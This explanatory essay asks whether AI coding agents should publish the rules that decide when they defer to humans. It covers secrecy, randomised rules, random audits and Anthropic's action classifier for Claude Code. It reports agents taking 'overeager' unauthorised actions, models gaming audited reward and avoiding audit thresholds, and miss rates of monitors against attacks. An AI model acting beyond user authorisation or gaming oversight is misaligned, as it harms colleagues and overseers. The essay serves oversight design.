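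Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a rule secret makes it less accurate whenever the share of users whose outcome changes because they misjudged the rule is more than twice the published rule's error rate. They then used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending platform, to simulate applicants who learned from other people's results and adjusted details such as card use. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. With few results to learn from, about half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under the published rule did not get one. Secrecy therefore puts people with few connections at a disadvantage, because they see fewer results.

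The comparison is somewhat unfair to secrecy, because the designer set a high bar assuming that applicants would know where it was. A designer who expected them not to know would set a lower one. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy improved accuracy, and in the Kenya experiment the ordinary rules made larger errors once people knew them. Secrecy seems most harmful when a designer hides a rule that works only if people know it.

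Secrecy can also make it harder for the designer to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who meets users one at a time and revises the rule after mistakes. If the designer hides the rule, users respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule's weight is multiplied by γ every round. The table shows how the worst-case number of mistakes grows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

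| What users respond to | Worst-case mistakes grow with |
|---|---|
| The current rule, which the designer publishes | k_out × d |
| A weighted average of past rules | at most k_in × k_out × d / (1 − γ) |

Here k_out is the largest number of inputs that one user could present, k_in is the largest number of original inputs that could end up looking the same, and d measures how complex the set of possible rules is. If γ is 0.9, the last factor alone multiplies the limit by 10. Shao and colleagues prove that each of the two extra factors is unavoidable in some situations, but not that both apply in full at once. A very cautious designer can also keep mistakes to roughly the number of candidate rules, which helps if there are few candidates.

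The k_in factor comes from users who can't get a yes. If they know the rule, they have no reason to change their input, so the designer sees their true input and learns from the mistake. Users who don't know the rule may make a change that doesn't work, and many different users can end up presenting the same input. The designer then can't tell which kind of user the rule got wrong. The other factor comes from users' memory. After the designer finds a better rule, users go on responding to the old ones for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so the mistakes continue.

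These are worst-case limits, and they assume that some rule in the designer's set would make no mistakes if users knew it. They are a poor guide to how many mistakes to expect from a typical agent. But k_in is probably large for text, since people in very different situations can all write "I've checked these".

An agent that can ask has an advantage over a lender, because a misunderstanding leads to a question instead of a refusal. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the designer defers on scores within 1 of zero and loses 0.3 for each deferral. If users know the threshold, the loss is 0.075. If they think it is 0.9, nobody gets a wrong answer, but the system also defers needlessly on all the qualified users between 0 and 1, which doubles the loss to 0.15.

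Secrecy is most justified when users get few tries and a single false claim can do great harm. Users of coding agents get dozens of tries a day, so an exact threshold is unlikely to stay secret for long. Honest users also need to know when the agent will ask. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight wants to know what will make it stop, and someone who wants to approve every outgoing message needs to know that the agent will wait for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can write rules that force a prompt before particular commands, even when automated review is on.

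It therefore seems sensible to publish which actions lead to questions and what information would settle them. A developer can still withhold details that don't help honest users, such as which requests a reviewer will check.

### Rules that involve chance

A designer can publish a rule and still leave its outcome uncertain. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of the population is qualified and scores 2, while the other half is unqualified and scores 1. Changing a 1 into a 2 uses up half the value of being accepted. Any fixed rule is right only 50% of the time, because if it accepts only 2s, everyone presents a 2.

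If the designer instead accepts every 2 and a random half of the 1s, changing a 1 into a 2 raises the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth exactly what the change costs, so nobody gains by making it. The designer is right about all the qualified people and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

Braverman and Garg also prove a more general result for a single score, under fairly simple assumptions about the effort needed to change it. If the aim is to maximize accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on gaming, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to change their score. That rule raises the chance of acceptance gradually, and the increase between two scores is never larger than the effort of moving from one to the other.

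This works badly when gaming takes little effort. If changing a 1 into a 2 took effort worth only 2% of the prize, the designer would have to accept 98% of the 1s, and accuracy would be 51%. Typing a false sentence takes about that little effort, so an agent would gain almost nothing by randomizing its responses to users' claims.

The designer also has to keep the rule random after the gaming stops. Once nobody is gaming it, the scores are accurate, and a sharp cut-off between 1 and 2 looks perfect on the latest data. A developer who retrained the rule automatically would remove the randomness, and the gaming would come back. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness. They suggest making the inputs noisier instead of randomizing the rule, because it is easier to commit to not having information than to ignoring it.

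Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best random rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, because the designer can put all the probability on a single rule. They prove that the best random rule is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules that no user can game with the same change. For example, an agent could choose at random between two checks that require different evidence. But two checks will rarely be equally good, and a user who can write anything may be able to satisfy both.

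### Reviewing requests at random

Chance is more useful for deciding which requests a person will review. Let r be the probability of review, G what a user gains from a false claim and L what the user loses if a reviewer catches it. Review deters the false claim when

r × L ≥ G.

If writing "I've checked these" without checking saves users two minutes, and getting caught loses them 30, perhaps because the agent then asks about everything for the rest of the day, the developer needs to review at least 2/30 of such requests, or about 7%, so that false claims don't save time on average. Knowing this rate doesn't help users avoid review, because requests are chosen at random regardless of their wording.

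The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every false claim. If they catch only a share s, the required rate rises to G/(s × L). The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and reviewers who did no better at catching false claims would have to review 49% of requests. Someone who compares the claim with the project's records should do much better than someone clicking through prompts. Still, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a paper on audit policies, lists noisy or partial checking as an open problem.

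Random review also delays honest users. If a review holds up the work for three minutes, a 7% review rate adds an average of about 12 seconds per request. If reviewers also reject one honest claim in 20, the 30-minute penalty adds another six seconds. Although the average is small, one honest request in 300 would bring a half-hour penalty that the user did nothing to deserve.

Such mistakes are likely if reviewers must rely on their own judgement. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer should therefore penalise only claims that the records clearly contradict. When an action is easy to undo, the reviewer can review it afterwards so nobody has to wait.

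Random review is simplest to design when the agent can approve everyone who qualifies. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold gets what they applied for, but much harder to find when only a fixed number of top-ranked applicants do. Deferral resembles the harder problem when there are too few reviewers to handle every request.

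By the formula, reviewing 7% of requests with a 30-minute penalty deters people about as well as reviewing 1% with a 200-minute penalty. An experiment on language models suggests that frequent, mild penalties work better. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) audited models during training and held the product of audit probability and penalty constant. Each tenfold increase in the probability raised the models' win rate with a judge by 3.9 percentage points. Auditing 2% of responses with a very large penalty gave a win rate of 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits, although it halved a separate index of reward capture. A plausible reason is that a model rarely encounters such a penalty and so learns little from it. Users can read about a penalty before they incur it, so the result may not apply to them.

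Random review supplies labels for cases that avoided deferral, even when it deters nobody. At a 7% review rate, a thousand requests with the phrase "I've checked these" produce 70 labels. If the share of these requests that are mistaken rises from 5% to 40% as the phrase spreads, reviewers will find about 28 mistakes instead of three or four.

The developer should set the review rate in advance and keep to it even if reviewers find nothing wrong, because finding nothing may mean the reviews are working.

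### Judging actions by what they would do

A rule is harder to game if it depends less on how a request sounds and more on what the action would do. Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode, the automated review in Claude Code, describes a rule of this kind. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and a project's history makes edits easy to review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model instructed to judge each action by its real-world effect and by whether the user authorised it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, since the user never chose that job and it may belong to someone else.

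The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic let it read those too, it caught fewer unauthorised actions. It caught the most when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Users' words are easy to fake, but they are the main evidence of what users want, so a developer can't simply leave them out.

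Consent differs from most claims because a user gives it by stating it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a general request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a project's history, but a request that names that action does. A user who learns this and names the action is clarifying the request, not gaming the rule. Publishing this part of the rule therefore does little harm, provided the user has the right to authorise the action. The default rule against sending private data outside the organisation applies whatever the user says.

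A claim about the world, such as "nobody else uses this database", may be false even if the user states it clearly. Records are better evidence, and the classifier now uses them in some cases. Anthropic said in August that the classifier checks whether a destination is public or private before code goes there. It also looks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it.

The classifier uses a fast filter to flag anything that might be dangerous, then a slower stage to reason about the flagged actions. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on the 52 unauthorised actions mentioned earlier, which it calls "overeager".

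| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The value of the slower stage depends on how common overeager actions are. If they make up one action in a thousand, the slower stage prevents about 810 false alarms in 10,000 actions and lets through about one more overeager action. That is worthwhile only if the extra overeager action does less harm than 810 needless blocks. On a shared live system, that action might do more harm, and Anthropic recommends careful human review for such systems.

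Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Many of the misses depended on consent, so judging consequences still requires interpreting what people say. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this is difficult because users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it from context. The study also notes that developers' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that outside testing found a miss rate as high as 81%.

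Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. On synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old version caught. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% miss rate isn't comparable with the 17% for overeager actions.

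False alarms do less harm here than in a system that asks the user every time. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to a retry and needs no human attention. If repeated blocks trigger the fallback to a person and nobody is there, Claude Code stops. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary session would take about 5,000 actions to reach the limit of twenty blocks by chance. But real false alarms probably cluster, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try several similar actions.

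When an agent defers, the session's user normally takes over. That works when the agent has misunderstood the user, but it protects colleagues less if the user wants the action to go ahead regardless. An employer worried about shared systems should send those cases to someone other than the user.

### Asking fewer and cheaper questions

A developer can also reduce the incentive to game the rule by having the AI ask users less often, for example by predicting their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should share with various tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. They then built a model to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences.

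The model made the right decision 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, and refused 14.8% of those they would have granted. Because users granted 69% of requests, this means about five false grants and ten false refusals per 100 requests. The model did much better than always granting permission, which would have been right 69% of the time, but someone who cares about privacy may not want a private item shared by mistake in one of every 20 requests.

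The developer can let the model decide only when it is confident. The model was 94.4% accurate on the 26% of requests where its confidence was highest. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26 itself, get one or two of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 74. Cutting the average delay by a quarter would reduce how far a user would go to avoid it by only about 13%, under the square-root rule in the earlier model of users' incentives.

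The predictions depend heavily on the user's history. Without any history, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always granted permission. Including the user's decisions on one to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%. Some users remained hard to predict because they shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, and accuracy for one of them was 49%. The test counted only answers of "always share" or "never share", so it left out cases in which people wanted to decide each time, which are probably harder to predict.

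Users can also distort a history of answers. If someone approves every prompt just to dismiss it, the model learns to predict that they consent to everything. The agent then asks less often and gets fewer answers that could correct the prediction. To counter this, it could still ask about a small random share of the requests for which the model's confidence is high. Predicting what a user wants also doesn't protect other people, so these predictions are better suited to the user's own data than to a shared database.

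Removing questions may save less time than it seems to. In Yan's study, people who set standing rules saw fewer prompts, but their total time, including setting the rules, was 129 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approved every action. That difference could be due to chance. Making each question easier to answer may help more. An agent that has found eight old branches could list them, mark the ones already merged, and let the user choose with one click. This also gives the user something more specific to check than "May I delete these branches?"

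### A plan for testing a rule

Before publishing a rule, the developer should record, over a few weeks of ordinary use, how often the agent asks, how users word their requests, and how often random review finds that the agent was wrong to act. The developer can then publish the rule to some users before others, so that a model update in the same month isn't mistaken for an effect of disclosure.

Asking rates are easy to measure, but error rates need more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong actions from 5% to 8%, the developer needs about 1,050 reviewed actions from before disclosure and another 1,050 from after it. At a 7% review rate, that requires about 15,000 actions in each period. A small team could instead review a larger share for a few weeks. The developer should also check the agent's questions for the opposite kind of gaming, where users try to trigger a question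 to get a person's attention. Some users may be doing this if the agent asks more after disclosure and reviewers find that it would usually have been right to act.

The next step is to look for clustering near the threshold, as economists do with tax thresholds. Records from before disclosure show how scores were distributed when fewer users knew the rule, so the analysis doesn't have to assume a smooth distribution. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used a similar comparison when some audits targeted responses with scores above a threshold. The excess just below the threshold was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which gave the model no threshold to avoid. The 3.7% estimate had a margin of error from 0.1% to 7.5%, so even a real effect can be hard to detect.

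Moving the threshold slightly for a random group of users would be a stronger test, since a cluster that users create should move with it. A single sentence can push a request far past the threshold, so the developer should also track phrases that become more common after disclosure. If requests containing a phrase go wrong more often as the phrase spreads, the agent should give that phrase less weight.

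The developer should have people review a random sample of cases for as long as the rule is in use. A computer should draw the sample without regard to wording, confidence or user. Cases the agent defers can't replace this sample. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a threshold deliberately selects which cases people see, and that a different threshold would send them cases of different difficulty.

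Deferred requests and randomly reviewed actions also need different weights. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests and defers 100, and reviewers find that it would have been wrong on 20 of those. It acts on the other 900, and a random review of 63 finds six mistakes. Without weights, that is 26 errors in 163 cases, or 16%. But each randomly reviewed case represents about 14 of the 900, so the six mistakes represent about 86. The error rate across all requests is then about 106 in 1,000, or 11%. A developer who retrained the rule on the unweighted cases would make the agent too cautious.

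Finding rare mistakes requires larger samples. If the agent is wrong in 1% of the cases where it acts, 70 random reviews have about an even chance of finding no mistakes, while 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer should also include a few cases with known answers to measure how many mistakes the reviewers miss.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating an evaluation whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes. Publishing a deferral rule can by itself change the mix of cases, so the developer should repeat the evaluation after publication and after each model update.
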